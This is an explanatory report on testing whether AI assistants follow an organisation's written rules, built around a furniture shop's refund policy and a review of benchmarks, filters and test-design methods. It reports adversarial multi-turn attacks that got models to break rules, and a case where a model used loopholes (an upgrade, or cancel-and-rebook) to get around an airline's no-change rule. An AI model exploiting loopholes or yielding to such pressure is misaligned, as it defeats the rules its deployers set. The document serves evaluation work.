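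The paper's breakdown of failures should also be read with caution. It reports that proprietary models failed on disguised requests mostly by refusing and then giving the prohibited content anyway. A model sorted all the failed replies into three categories, each of which involves breaking or undermining a rule. But the judge had already found that about 72% of those replies complied with the rules, and there was no category for compliant replies.

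Two later studies find far fewer failures on single rules. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 1,100 of the prohibitions in rule sets that a model had written for 300 business uses of AI across 30 industries. A model judge rated each reply from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (clear violation). *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on single rules as a baseline for a study of combined rules. It counted a reply as wrong if the reply left out something required or included something forbidden.

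| Study | What counted as a failure | Failure rate on single rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | No outright refusal, or a broken rule | 60% to 87% |
| Choi and colleagues, re-marked | A broken rule | about 11% on average |
| Varshney and colleagues | Judge's rating of 4 or 5 | 1.2% to 12.4% |
| Varshney and colleagues | Judge's rating of 5 | 0.2% to 3.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | Required content missing or forbidden content present | 2.4% to 4.2% |

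The choice of models does not explain the gap, because the first two studies both tested Llama 3.3 70B. It failed on 63% of plain prohibited requests in one and 7.4% in the other, even on the looser count. Most of the gap disappears when only broken rules count as failures. The studies also mark mixed requests differently. Choi and colleagues required a refusal even if a prohibited request also touched on a permitted topic, whereas Liu and colleagues counted it as an error to refuse a request that the assistant could properly answer in part.

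An organisation therefore has to decide what kind of response it wants before it can use either kind of figure. A clinic may insist on a clear refusal so that no patient mistakes general information for an answer about their own dose, while the carmaker may accept a change of subject.

Varshney and colleagues also ran their test without the rules in the prompt. GPT-4o's failure rate, counting ratings of 4 and 5, was 37.6% without the rules and 1.2% with them. A standard content-moderation model, which looks for harms such as violence and abuse, flagged only 0.2% of GPT-4o's replies in the run without rules, so it missed nearly all the violations.

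### Users who keep pushing

A single request is an easy test because customers who don't get what they want can ask again. Varshney and colleagues first tested conversations in which a few permitted questions led up to a prohibited one. Failure rates were low, between 0.1% and 7.9%, when only responses with the worst rating counted as failures. They then had other models plan and carry out attacks, adapting each message to the previous reply. Under these attacks, the tested models broke between 25% (GPT-4o) and 84% (Qwen3 8B) of the rules.

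These figures reflect determined attackers, who had five strategies for each rule and up to seven turns for each strategy. A rule counted as broken if any of the five strategies worked. If each strategy had the same independent chance of success p, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − (1 − p)^5, so a result of 25% would correspond to about 6% per conversation, and 84% to about 31%. Real strategies are not independent, so these conversions are rough, but they give a better idea of what one persistent customer could achieve.

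The judge was also less reliable on these conversations. On a sample of 26 replies, its agreement with human markers had a kappa of 0.51, compared with 0.73 between the two humans. Some of the supposed violations had little to do with the rule under attack. The models are old, and the study did not test whether they refused requests they should have accepted.

For the furniture shop, the contrast between the two kinds of conversation is more useful than the exact rates. A model that correctly offers store credit on day 31 may give way if the customer argues for six more messages, and customers have money to gain from arguing. A test set of single questions would not show this.

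### Requests that fall under several rules

A customer's message can also involve several rules at once. One might write: "My £900 sofa came three weeks ago and I hate it. Refund me today, and tell me when you'll collect the old one and deliver the new one." R1 entitles the customer to a full refund, R3 requires a person to approve it first, and R4 prohibits giving any delivery date that is not in the order system. An assistant could follow each of these rules in separate conversations and still get this reply wrong.

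Liu and colleagues tested such combinations with 30 invented companies that had 882 rules between them. They broke each rule into parts, looked for rules likely to apply to the same request, and had a model write requests that would involve those rules together. Each of the 900 requests came with a list of what the reply had to contain and avoid. Nine models answered all the requests. Their error rates averaged 33.1%, ranging from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

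Five of the models also answered simpler versions of the requests, each involving only one of the rules. Their error rates on these were 2.4% to 4.2%. The models got every simple version right but the combined request wrong in 14% to 43% of cases, depending on the model.

Models had trouble when one rule limited what another allowed. When a request involved several rules that did not affect one another, the error rate was only 1.3%. Length did not explain the errors either, since the shortest quarter of combined requests produced about as many as the longest. For seven of the nine models, the hardest kind of request was one where the assistant had to meet a condition before going on, as R3 requires before a large refund.

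The 33% figure depends heavily on how Liu and colleagues produced the requests. They told the model writing them to make each rule easy on its own but the combination tempting to get wrong. In a separate comparison using two models, the error rate was 32% on requests written this way, but 4% when the writing model was shown the company's rules and asked for realistic requests involving several of them. An ordinary request that falls under several rules is therefore much less likely to cause an error than the 33% figure suggests, although a busy shop will eventually receive some of the difficult ones.

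Better evidence about ordinary requests comes from 1,000 real exchanges with one company's deployed chatbots, which people labelled by hand.

| Rules that applied | Exchanges | Wrong replies | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear rule | 183 | 4 | 2.2% |
| One rule | 341 | 32 | 9.4% |
| Several rules | 476 | 138 | 29.0% |

Nobody had picked these requests to be difficult, and nearly half involved several rules. The exchanges with several rules accounted for 79% of all the errors. The error rate for single rules was at least twice what the same study measured with invented companies. These results come from only one company, and Liu and colleagues do not describe the model or prompt behind its chatbots, so another company's rates could be very different. Requests that involve several rules may also be harder for other reasons. Still, this is the strongest evidence in any of these studies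 that combined rules cause errors in practice.

Liu and colleagues also sent 30 requests, again designed to expose errors, to each of the public chatbots of three American cities, Tampa, Denver and Seabrook. They judged 44 of the 90 replies wrong, but they had to reconstruct the rules from public documents, so a chatbot may sometimes have been following internal instructions they could not see. The test shows that deployed systems fail in the same ways as the simulated ones, but it does not measure how often residents get wrong answers.

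### Using a model to catch violations

If an assistant does not reliably follow the rules, an organisation can have a second model check for violations. The simplest arrangement is a pre-filter, which reads each request before the assistant does and blocks the prohibited ones. Choi and colleagues used a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 Nano, as a pre-filter for five of their assistants, and the pass rate on plain prohibited requests rose to about 97%.

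The paper's text says that the filter also achieved over 96% on disguised prohibited requests, but its results table gives 54% to 61%. The table's figures are still a large improvement, but they mean that about two in five of these requests failed. The filter also wrongly blocked many customers. On permitted requests that looked prohibited, the assistants' pass rate fell from 80–97% without the filter to 35–38% with it.

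No filter was good at both blocking disguised prohibited requests and letting through permitted ones that looked prohibited. Gemini 2.5 Flash was stricter than GPT-4.1 Nano, blocking 85% of the disguised requests but letting through only 28% of the permitted ones. Gemma 3 4B was more lenient, blocking only 14% of the disguised requests and letting through 61% of the permitted ones.

Few real customers send requests that a model has designed to look suspicious, so the filter would do less damage in practice. But GPT-4.1 Nano also wrongly blocked about 5% of plain permitted requests. If a shop received 1,000 plain requests a day and 20 were prohibited, the filter would stop 19 of those 20 and turn away about 50 honest customers. A filter that can only allow or block is also unsuitable for the £900 sofa request, where the assistant should answer part and withhold the rest.

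*Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tests request filtering on a technology company's concerns, such as leaked trade secrets and malicious code. The test has nine rules and 225 requests, and the filter must detect prohibited requests and identify the rule each one breaks. Many compliant requests share words with a rule. For example, one rule forbids asking for temporary session files, and a compliant request asks to store some working files temporarily.

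Across six openly available models and 13 checking methods, the best combination of model and method was right 55% of the time. About 53% of the requests were compliant, so a filter that approved everything would have scored almost as well. The second-best result, 53%, came from Gemma 3 1B, a tiny model that approved nearly everything and correctly identified under 2% of the prohibited requests. Cisneros-Velarde takes this score as a reason to consider smaller models, but Gemma 3 1B would give a company worried about trade secrets almost no protection.

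The winning model, gpt-oss-120B, was much more useful than you would expect from its 55% score. It flagged 92% of the prohibited requests, though often for the wrong reason. It also flagged 46% of the compliant ones.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find violations after the event. A model reads a finished conversation and a rule set, and must list every rule that the conversation broke. Each of the 1,000 conversations comes with three rule sets. The first has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third has a similar structure but uses invented terms that the model has to learn from the text. GPT-5.5 produced exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases with the first set, 35.3% with the second and 12.9% with the third. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well, with 58.1%, 30.4% and 13.7%.

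Getting every rule in a list right is hard, even for a model that rarely misjudges a single rule. A model that judges each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, will get all 16 right in 52% of cases (0.96^16) and all 29 right in 31%. GPT-5.5's first two results are close to these figures, so the longer rule set could account for most of the drop between them. At the third level, the same accuracy would give 26%, about twice what GPT-5.5 achieved, so the unfamiliar terms did make the task harder.

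Errors in the answer key may also have lowered the scores. Other models set the key by voting, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with its answers over 90% of the time. If even 1% of the labels for individual rules were wrong, a perfect model could match only about 85% of the shorter lists.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 mainly on the harder levels. Raising its reasoning effort from low to the highest setting improved a partial-credit score by 5.5 points at the second level and 14.5 at the third, but made little difference at the first. Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5 at minimal effort and found that it had the lowest pass rate of the seven main models on both kinds of prohibited request. The minimal setting may have contributed to that result. However, their requests mostly test one rule at a time, so more effort might not have helped much, although GPT-5 is an older model and "minimal"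 is a lower setting than "low".

It is less clear whether a checker should see one rule at a time. In *SafePyramid*, showing rules one at a time raised the second-level score of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, a model built for checking, from 2% to 42%. Cisneros-Velarde found that it lowered gpt-oss-120B's accuracy from 55% to 28%. Accuracy may have fallen because each extra check is another chance of a false alarm. If each of nine checks wrongly flags 10% of compliant requests, and the errors are independent, 61% of compliant requests will be flagged at least once. The shop would have to try both methods on its own rules.

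### Agents that change records

The tests described so far involve only words, but the furniture shop's assistant can also pay out money. The best-known public tests of whether such agents follow rules belong to the τ-bench family, which began in 2024. An agent receives a written set of rules and talks to a simulated customer of an airline or an online retailer, using tools to look up and change records. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives refund policies and change fees as examples of the rules. A successor, τ²-bench, added a telecoms company, where the agent can only instruct the customer on some of the steps, and the customer has to carry them out.

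*PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that each task in τ²-bench requires the agent either to refuse or to make a correct change. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state and certain statements about the conversation are true. This is much closer to the shop's situation than a test of chat alone, because a wrongly paid refund would show up in the records.

A success rate on τ²-bench does not measure how often an agent follows the rules. An agent can fail without breaking a rule, for example because it cannot work out how to change a booking, and it can also succeed after breaking one. *CXBench* mentions an agent that processes a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation. If the customer did want the return, the final database looks right.

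*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses the airline and retail tasks partly because the correct response to many of them is to refuse. An agent that does nothing on those refusal tasks leaves the database in the correct state, so checking the database alone can't show whether the agent followed the rules or was confused. Checks on the conversation may catch a confused agent.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) deals with part of this problem by measuring compliance separately from task completion. It turns the rules that a program can check when a tool is called into 45 formal rules covering 43 tools, and checks each call against them without using the benchmark's own solution. An agent's record can therefore show that it finished a task but broke a rule, or that it kept every rule but got nothing done. The shop needs both measures, because an assistant that hands every customer to a person would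 never make an unauthorised refund but would be no use.

### What a general skill says about one shop

All these studies measure the general ability to read rules supplied in a prompt and apply them. Models clearly have this ability to some degree. GPT-4o broke far fewer rules when given them, and training on seven organisations carried over to an eighth. The results can help a shop draw up a shortlist, and they also suggest which situations it should test hardest. The shop should expect a current model to handle most plain requests about R1 correctly, and should worry more about large refunds, mixed requests and customers who argue.

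However, the skill does not carry over reliably from one organisation to another. Among the seven main models in Choi and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B had the second-highest average pass rate on plain prohibited requests. It tied for first at the carmaker, with 56%, but came last at the financial firm, with 14%. These scores reward outright refusals, so they may partly reflect how readily the model refuses on different subjects. Even so, if the financial firm had chosen Llama for its high average, it would have picked the model that scored lowest of the seven on its own rules.

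The invented organisations also leave out some of what makes real rules difficult. Varshney and colleagues removed every rule that depended on tools, databases or other information outside the conversation, because they could not check it. That would exclude all five of the furniture shop's rules, since each depends on an order record, a payment or an approval. Liu and colleagues' chatbots had no access to tools or customer accounts either. τ-bench does include records, but newer models may have trained on its rules, which have been public since 2024, while no model has trained on the shop's rules.

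Using models as judges also makes the absolute error rates uncertain. When Liu and colleagues had five models mark the same set of replies, the overall error rate ranged from 33% to 70%. The judges ranked the nine tested models in a similar order, so the results are better for comparing models than for predicting how many mistakes one will make. The judge used for the main results missed 30% of the errors people found, which suggests its 33% average is too low for that set of requests.

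The newest models in these comparisons, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may well make fewer mistakes. The shop would still need to check a lower error rate against how many requests it handles. At a 2% error rate, an assistant that handles 1,000 requests a week makes 20 mistakes, and the shop cannot tell from a public benchmark whether these are clumsy sentences or mistaken £900 payments.

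Better rule-following also cannot settle what the shop's rules mean. Suppose a customer returns the £900 sofa on day 40. Under R2, they get store credit, and under R3, a refund above £500 needs a person's approval. The assistant must wait for approval if store credit counts as a refund, but otherwise it can issue the credit immediately. Two excellent models could interpret the same five rules differently, and only the shop can say which is right.

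## How are written rules turned into test cases?

Each of the furniture shop's five rules is one sentence long, but a test also needs a customer, an order with a price and a delivery date, a message, and a statement of what the assistant may do in reply. To turn the rules into tests, engineers collect them, split each one into parts, give it a permanent number, describe situations in which it matters, and fill those situations with data. The steps are simple, but they reveal questions that the rules leave open and that only the shop can answer.

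### Collecting the rules

Some rules are already in documents, such as the shop's terms of sale or the returns desk handbook. These were written for people to read, so they can be hard to test. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026), which describes a system that checks contracts against a company's guidelines, notes that such guidelines often consist of examples, preferred positions and exceptions. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), which describes a method for specifying and testing companies' AI agents, says that requirements usually cover the case where everything goes well and leave out what the agent must refuse.

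The staff who apply the rules know about exceptions that the written version leaves out. A developer who asks the returns desk about its last ten awkward cases may learn that staff still give cash refunds on day 31 if day 30 was a bank holiday. The returns manager then has to decide whether the assistant should also make this exception or whether only staff may do so.

OpenAI's guidance for businesses describes a cycle of specifying, measuring and improving. Technical staff and domain experts first write down what counts as success at each decision and what to avoid. The team then runs the system on its examples in conditions close to real use, fixes the errors, and adds any new kinds of error to the tests. OpenAI calls the process "iterative and messy", so the shop should start testing before its list of rules is perfect.

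### Trigger, scope and effect

A rule written as a sentence often leaves out when it applies. Liu and colleagues, whose study of combined rules is cited above, address this by splitting each rule into three parts. The trigger is the condition under which the rule applies, the scope is the part of the response it governs, and the effect is what it requires or forbids there. In a rule that bars a food-product chatbot from giving personalised medical advice, the trigger is a health question, the scope is any medical recommendation in the response, and the effect is a prohibition.

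Liu and colleagues use six effects: permit, prohibit, require a gate (a condition to meet first, such as an identity check), disclose particular information, withhold particular information, and route the request to another person or channel. The shop's rules come out like this:

| Rule | Trigger | Scope | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Refund request up to day 30 | Repayment | Permit a full refund |
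| R2 | Refund request from day 31 to day 60 | Repayment | Permit store credit; prohibit cash |
| R3 | Refund above £500 | The payment | Require a gate (a person's approval) |
| R4 | Assistant mentions a delivery date | The date | Prohibit dates not in the order system |
| R5 | Assistant cannot read the order record | The whole reply | Disclose the problem; route to a person |

R2 and R5 each contain two instructions, and each instruction needs its own check because an assistant can follow one and break the other. For example, it might offer store credit on day 31 and then pay cash when the customer complains.

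The six effects cover most rules for chatbots. When Liu and colleagues applied them to 14,309 clauses from invented companies, all but 1.1% fitted at least one. The effects fit less well when an assistant pays out money. R1 is closest to a permission, but the shop owes the customer that refund, so a test of R1 must also fail an assistant that politely refuses to pay it.

A person should check how the rules have been split into clauses, even if a model produces the first draft. Liu and colleagues had two models independently judge whether 120 extracted clauses were faithful to the original rules, and the models agreed on only 81% of them.

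Writing down the trigger also shows what is missing from it. R1 applies until 30 days after delivery, but a customer may write just before midnight on day 30, get a reply on day 31, and send the chair back a week later. The developer has to ask the returns manager which date counts.

Each rule also needs an identifier that never changes. In Song's method, a retired rule keeps its number and its replacement gets a new one. If the shop replaced R2 with a rule that offered credit up to day 90, the new rule would be R6. Anyone reading last year's test results would know that "R2 passed" referred to the 60-day limit.

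### Four kinds of scenario

Song puts a scenario between the rule and the test case. The scenario describes a situation in words, including what information is available and how the conversation develops, and the test case supplies the actual data. One scenario can therefore have dozens of test cases, and the returns manager can read and correct the scenarios without looking at any code.

Song requires four kinds of scenario:

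- Nominal scenarios are ordinary requests, such as a refund on a £320 bookcase that arrived ten days ago.
- Boundary scenarios cover the edges of a rule and requests that are unclear.
- Failure scenarios involve missing information or a broken tool.
- Adversarial scenarios involve someone who is hostile or who asks for something they have no right to.

In one of Song's failure scenarios, an assistant checks product reviews against a company's guidelines, but the service that stores the guidelines is down. A customer asks whether a review will pass and, when told about the outage, presses for a best guess. The assistant should leave the review unpublished, say that it cannot retrieve the guidelines, and send the review to a person. The shop can test R5 with almost the same script, using a customer who says "just tell me roughly" after hearing that the order system is unavailable.

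A short program can check that every rule has at least one scenario, as Song's method does. The shop could also draw a grid with its five rules down the side and the four kinds of scenario across the top. Some of the 20 cells may stay empty for good reasons, but someone should review each one.

### Days 30, 31, 60 and 61

Boundary cases matter because an assistant can misread a limit and still answer nearly every case correctly. Suppose it treats R1 as covering fewer than 30 days instead of up to 30. It will give the wrong answer on day 30 and the right answer on every other day. If the shop picked 100 delivery dates at random from the previous 60 days, there would be a 19% chance that none fell on day 30. A single test case set on day 30 will find the mistake if the assistant makes it every time.

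A first set of cases for the shop might look like this:

| Days since delivery | Price | Order record | Acceptable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | £320 | Complete | £320 refunded |
| 31 | £320 | Complete | £320 store credit, no cash |
| 60 | £320 | Complete | £320 store credit, no cash |
| 61 | £320 | Complete | Undecided |
| 10 | £500.00 | Complete | £500 refunded, no approval needed |
| 10 | £500.01 | Complete | Nothing paid until a person approves |
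| 45 | £620 | Complete | Undecided |
| Unknown | £320 | Lookup fails | Assistant says so and hands over; nothing paid |

None of the five rules covers day 61. Most people would infer that the customer gets nothing, but a customer with a faulty table may still have legal rights, so the shop might prefer the assistant to pass late requests to a person. The test writer has to ask the shop which it wants.

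The last column describes only the results, so the assistant can choose its wording. It can offer the store credit in one sentence or five, with or without an apology, as long as the customer gets £320 of credit and no cash.

### Two rules in one request

The £620 return on day 45 is undecided, like the £900 sofa returned on day 40, because it is unclear whether store credit counts as a refund under R3. Credit probably needs no approval if the shop introduced R3 to avoid paying out cash by mistake, but it probably does if the shop was worried about fraud, since £620 of credit is nearly as useful to a thief as the same amount in cash.

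The owner of R3 has to choose between these readings. If the test writer chose, the test would enforce a rule that the shop never made. The case should stay out of the results until the owner decides, and the decision should go into the text of R3 so that the assistant and the test use the same rule.

Five rules make only ten pairs, so the shop can go through them all by hand. A company with 30 rules has 435 pairs and needs a way to choose. Liu and colleagues first check whether the triggers could occur together in one believable request, and then whether the scopes concern the same content or process. Finally, they look for effects that have to be reconciled in a single reply. Four patterns covered 95% of the combinations they accepted while developing the method:

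- The assistant must answer one part of a request and leave out another. A customer within 30 days might ask for a refund and also for a delivery date that is not in the system (R1 and R4).
- It must meet a condition before it goes on, as with a large refund (R1 and R3).
- It must reveal some details from a record and withhold others.
- It must stop the usual process and hand over, as when the order system fails halfway through a refund (R1 and R5).

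### A missing record is not a zero

R5 depends on distinguishing a verified negative, where a fact was checked and the answer was no, from a failure to check, which gives no answer. Software often fails to preserve this distinction. Song illustrates it with a small program that divides electricity demand between two data centres, F-A and F-B.

In one test, the demand is 600 kW, F-B has 400 kW to spare, and F-A's record is missing. The first version of the program replaced the missing value with zero, a common shortcut. It allocated 400 kW to F-B and reported a 200 kW shortage, although F-A might have had plenty of capacity. In a companion test, F-A's record exists and shows zero, so reporting a 200 kW shortage is correct.

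A second version of the program checked for missing records before allocating anything. It reported the shortage only when F-A's capacity really was zero. When the record was missing, it reported insufficient evidence and named the site. The example shows that ordinary code can treat a missing record as zero capacity and then pass a language model a false figure that looks normal. It does not include a language model, so it cannot show how often models make the same mistake.

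Song labels each piece of required evidence as resolved, empty match (the search worked but found nothing), lookup error, or stale. Unless all the evidence is resolved, the agent must abstain or pass the decision to a person. An empty match can count as a verified negative, but only if the source is complete. For example, finding no match in a shop's system shows that there is no order only if the system holds every order, including those from online marketplaces.

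The shop should therefore test R5 with pairs of cases in which the same customer sends the same message. In one case, the order system shows that the wardrobe is still in the warehouse, and the assistant can say so. In the other, the system times out, and the assistant has to hand over.

A blank delivery date needs its own test case. Some software turns an empty date into 1 January 1970, which would make a new sofa more than 20,000 days old and put it well outside R2. It is also unclear whether R5 applies to a record that opens normally but has no date. Song recommends examining real records before settling the rules, because official descriptions of a database rarely mention blanks, mixed units or conflicting entries.

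### A permitted route that the test marked wrong

Even a carefully written test case can rest on an assumption that is not in the rules. Anthropic reported an example when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In one τ²-bench airline task, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to change flights. The airline's rules do not allow changes to such tickets, so the expected answer was a refusal.

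The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* describes another way the model found. The rules allowed any passenger to upgrade to a better cabin, where tickets could be changed, so the model proposed an upgrade followed by a change of flight. Anthropic's system card, a document about the model's behaviour and safety that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, mentions a second route, in which the model treated cancelling and rebooking as different from a modification. Both routes lowered the model's score.

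Anthropic's launch post presented the upgrade as a way of helping the customer that the benchmark did not allow for, while the system card called both routes loopholes. Which description fits depends on why the airline has the rule. The upgrade is consistent with the rule if the airline wants passengers to pay for flexibility, but it defeats the rule if the airline wants nobody on a basic ticket to change flights. The written rules did not specify the purpose, and the test was built on the assumption that it was the second.

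R3 has a similar gap. An assistant could repay £620 in two payments of £310, each below the limit, and a test that checks each payment separately would pass it. If the owner of R3 confirms that the limit applies to the whole order, the test should add up all repayments on that order and fail any unapproved total above £500.

Rewriting the rule can also change the model's behaviour. According to the system card, the model stopped doing this once the airline's rules explicitly stated that the aim was to prevent modifications by any route.

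### How much clearer wording helps

Malik and colleagues measured the effect of wording on a larger scale. They paired each of 95 guidelines from one company's internal playbook with each of five non-disclosure agreements, which gave 475 decisions about whether an agreement complied with a guideline. The company's legal team verified the correct answers. A model also produced a tightened version of each guideline, which replaced the original phrasing with a description of the effect the company wanted to avoid.

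GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, then made the 475 decisions with different versions of the text in its prompt. It was right 76.1% of the time with the raw guidelines, 82.0% with the tightened ones and 84.4% with both. An organisation that rewrites its rules should probably keep the original text in the prompt alongside the new version, since rewriting may lose information.

Most of the agreements complied with most of the guidelines, so a program that always answered "compliant" would have scored 86.5%, higher than the model did with any wording. Malik and colleagues also found that models working from the raw guidelines raised many false alarms. The comparison of wordings reports only overall accuracy, so the improvement could come from fewer false alarms, more violations found, or both.

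Their full system did much better, at 93.4%. In that system, the model only answers narrow questions about an agreement's text, such as whether a clause requires written confirmation of something disclosed orally and whether the deadline is ten days or less. A program then applies the rule to those answers to decide whether the agreement complies. The furniture shop could divide the work the same way, with the model finding out what the customer wants and ordinary code counting the days.

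### People change their criteria as they grade

Some gaps in a rule appear only when people look at real outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine practitioners evaluated a model that had picked out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. They used a tool that suggested criteria and asked them to mark outputs as good or bad. Five wanted to change their criteria as they went along, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

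Participants sometimes wanted to add a criterion because they had seen a new kind of bad output, and sometimes reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". One gave an output a bad mark just to be consistent with earlier marks.

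This was a small study of a task that the researchers supplied, but later work has found the same thing. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked experts and ordinary users in nutrition and maths teaching, as well as five language models, to write criteria before and after seeing a model's output. The criteria again changed between the two stages.

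The three groups also wrote different kinds of criteria. Experts wrote criteria based on facts, often as soon as they had read the prompt, while ordinary users cared more about whether an answer was easy to use. Models mostly wrote procedural checks. Only the people added criteria in response to errors or gaps in the output. An organisation that let a model write all its criteria could therefore end up with tests that pass whatever its assistant already does.

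*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) observes that many evaluation tools still have users state all their criteria at the start. It adds that finding criteria one at a time is not enough for scoring, because together they must determine how to score every input, including edge cases. The shop's missing day 61 is an example of a gap in such criteria.

Standards can also shift between rounds of grading. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) collected human ratings of research ideas in two waves and used control ideas to estimate how far the raters' standards had moved. The shop could check for similar drift by mixing ten old cases into each new grading session and seeing whether they still get the same verdicts.

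The shop has less reason to worry about drift in R1, where the limit is a number, than in a criterion such as politeness. The more serious danger is that people relax a rule because the system keeps breaking it. The two participants who changed "all" proper nouns to "most" were free to do so because the criterion was their own. But a developer who decides that the assistant only has to hand over most unreadable orders has changed the shop's rule without asking. Song's method prevents this by allowing only a rule's owner to change it, and never because the system fails to follow it.

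### Where the cases come from

OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends combining sources of test cases, including real traffic, historical records, examples written by experts and examples generated by a model. Each has a different weakness. Real conversations contain customers' typos and half-finished questions, but few of the rare requests that cost the most. Records of past refunds include goodwill payments that broke the written rules. Experts know which cases are difficult, but they have little time. Models can write hundreds of messages in a minute, but these may be neater than what customers type.

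The same guide lists easily forgotten features, many of which apply to the shop. A customer may write in another language, ask two things at once or send the single word "returns". A tool may return a field with an unclear name, such as "on" for an order number. OpenAI's business guidance adds that a team should invent rare cases that would be expensive for the system to get wrong.

Song suggests starting with synthetic cases, because they need no answers from experts and quickly reveal gaps in the rules. Experts then collect and label real cases. A synthetic case may join the trusted set only after an expert approves it.

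At least two experts should independently label a sample of the test cases before anyone relies on the set. If the returns manager and a senior colleague keep disagreeing about the same kind of case, Song treats this as a sign that the rule is ambiguous and sends it back to its owner, whereas a majority vote would hide the ambiguity.

### How many cases to start with

The first set can be small. Song's minimum is 8 to 20 scenarios for one important decision. OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design*, which builds a system to check expense receipts, also begins with a very small labelled set and expands it later. A participant in Shankar and colleagues' study thought everyone should look at 20 outputs before choosing any criteria. These figures come from experience, not experiments, but they suggest the shop's first set is a few days' work. The shop should keep the cases in its own ordinary files,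 since testing services can close. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform to shut down on 30 November 2026.

Which test cases the shop picks seems to matter more than how many it has, although the best-known evidence for this is weak. *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Comp-Comp, a method that aims to build test sets covering a whole field with little repetition. Comp-Comp represents each text as a point, with similar meanings close together. It then compares how densely the field's documents and the existing questions fill each area, and generates new questions where there are too few.

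In one experiment, Chen and colleagues cut a set of 24,591 questions to 424, or 1.7%. The five models they tested stayed in the same order, but their scores fell by an average of 13.5%, so it is odd that the paper also describes the two sets as performing equally. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a model scored 68.4% on all 1,273 questions and 78.6% on a selection of 28. A smaller test is useful only if it gives about the same result as the full one, yet Chen and colleagues present this difference as a benefit. With 28 questions, the margin of error is also about 15 points either way.

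The method also has a drawback for rules with sharp limits. Two messages that differ only in saying "30 days" or "31 days" have almost the same meaning, so removing near-duplicates might well drop one of them, even though that pair is the most useful in the set for testing R1 and R2.

Liu and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing ways to write test requests, keeping 12 requests per company for each method. The error rate was 4% when the writing model saw only the company's rules. Splitting the rules into clauses first raised it to 7.5%, and combining the clauses using the four patterns raised it to 10.7%. The full method also gave the writing model a particular mistake to aim for, such as giving information before checking the customer's identity, and this raised the error rate to 32%.

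The full method also had more candidates to choose from, but the comparison still suggests that the shop should list the mistakes that would hurt it most and write a case to provoke each one, rather than ask for twenty questions about refunds.

### Making more cases from a few

Software testers have older methods for getting more out of a small set of test cases. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, applied several of them to language software. It lists the abilities a system needs and uses three kinds of test for each. The simplest kind uses short, easy examples of one ability. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, such as replacing one person's name with another. A directional test makes a change that should push the output in a known direction.

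The second and third kinds are forms of metamorphic testing, which dates from the 1990s. It is useful when nobody knows the right output but people know how two outputs should be related. For example, a tester may not know the sine of an angle, but a program that computes sines should give the same value for 180 degrees minus that angle.

The shop can use this even where its rules are undecided. Nobody has settled whether the £620 return needs approval, but the answer should be the same whether the customer is polite or angry, and whether or not the message has spelling mistakes. If the assistant asks for approval in one case and not the other, one of its answers is wrong, whichever way the owner of R3 decides. But changing the delivery date from 30 days ago to 31 should change the refund from cash to store credit.

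Recent work on language models uses the same idea, though often without naming it. Song's method generates dozens of versions of each scenario, varying the phrasing and the kind of customer. Malik and colleagues test each contract rule by rewriting a compliant passage so that it breaks the rule but keeps its subject, then checking that the system detects the violation. Liu and colleagues compare each combined request with simpler versions that each involve only one of its rules, which shows whether the combination caused the error.

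Property-based testing, which became popular with a tool called QuickCheck in 2000, begins with a statement that should be true for every input. A program then generates many random inputs and looks for one that makes the statement false. Song's electricity example includes a check of this kind. Any division of 1,300 kW between the two sites passes if the parts add up to that total and neither site exceeds its capacity.

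For the shop, one such property is that no order more than 30 days old receives cash. A program can invent thousands of orders and check the payment records for violations. Running a language model on all of them costs money, and a failure may not happen again, so the shop would probably run a few hundred conversations with the model and save the thousands of orders for testing its payment code. The method works well for R1, R2 and R3 because a program can read the payments. R5 is harder because somebody or something has to judge whether the assistant told the customer that it could not read the order.

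## How is it decided whether an answer passes?

On day 31, a customer asks for a refund on a £320 table, and the assistant must give store credit, not cash. It could write "We can offer you £320 in store credit for the table", or "Since this is day 31, your account now has a £320 credit", or a longer reply with an apology. A conventional unit test would fail every correct reply except the one its author wrote down. Adding more replies to the test hardly helps, because there are too many acceptable ones to list.

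Song instead defines the expected result as a class of acceptable outcomes, any of which passes. For the £320 table, the class contains every run that ends with £320 of store credit, no cash paid and no cash promised. A grader has to accept everything in that class and reject everything outside it. The grader can be a ready-made metric, code, a model judge or an expert, and each makes different mistakes.

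### Ready-made metrics

ROUGE, a metric developed for summaries, counts the words an output shares with a reference text. Suppose the reference is "We can offer you £320 in store credit for the table". The reply "We can offer you £320 in cash for the table" breaks R2, but it shares nine words with the reference and scores 0.86 out of 1 on the simplest version of ROUGE. The correct reply about day 31 shares only "320" and "credit", and scores 0.17. Any pass mark between those scores would pass the reply that breaks R2 and fail the correct one.

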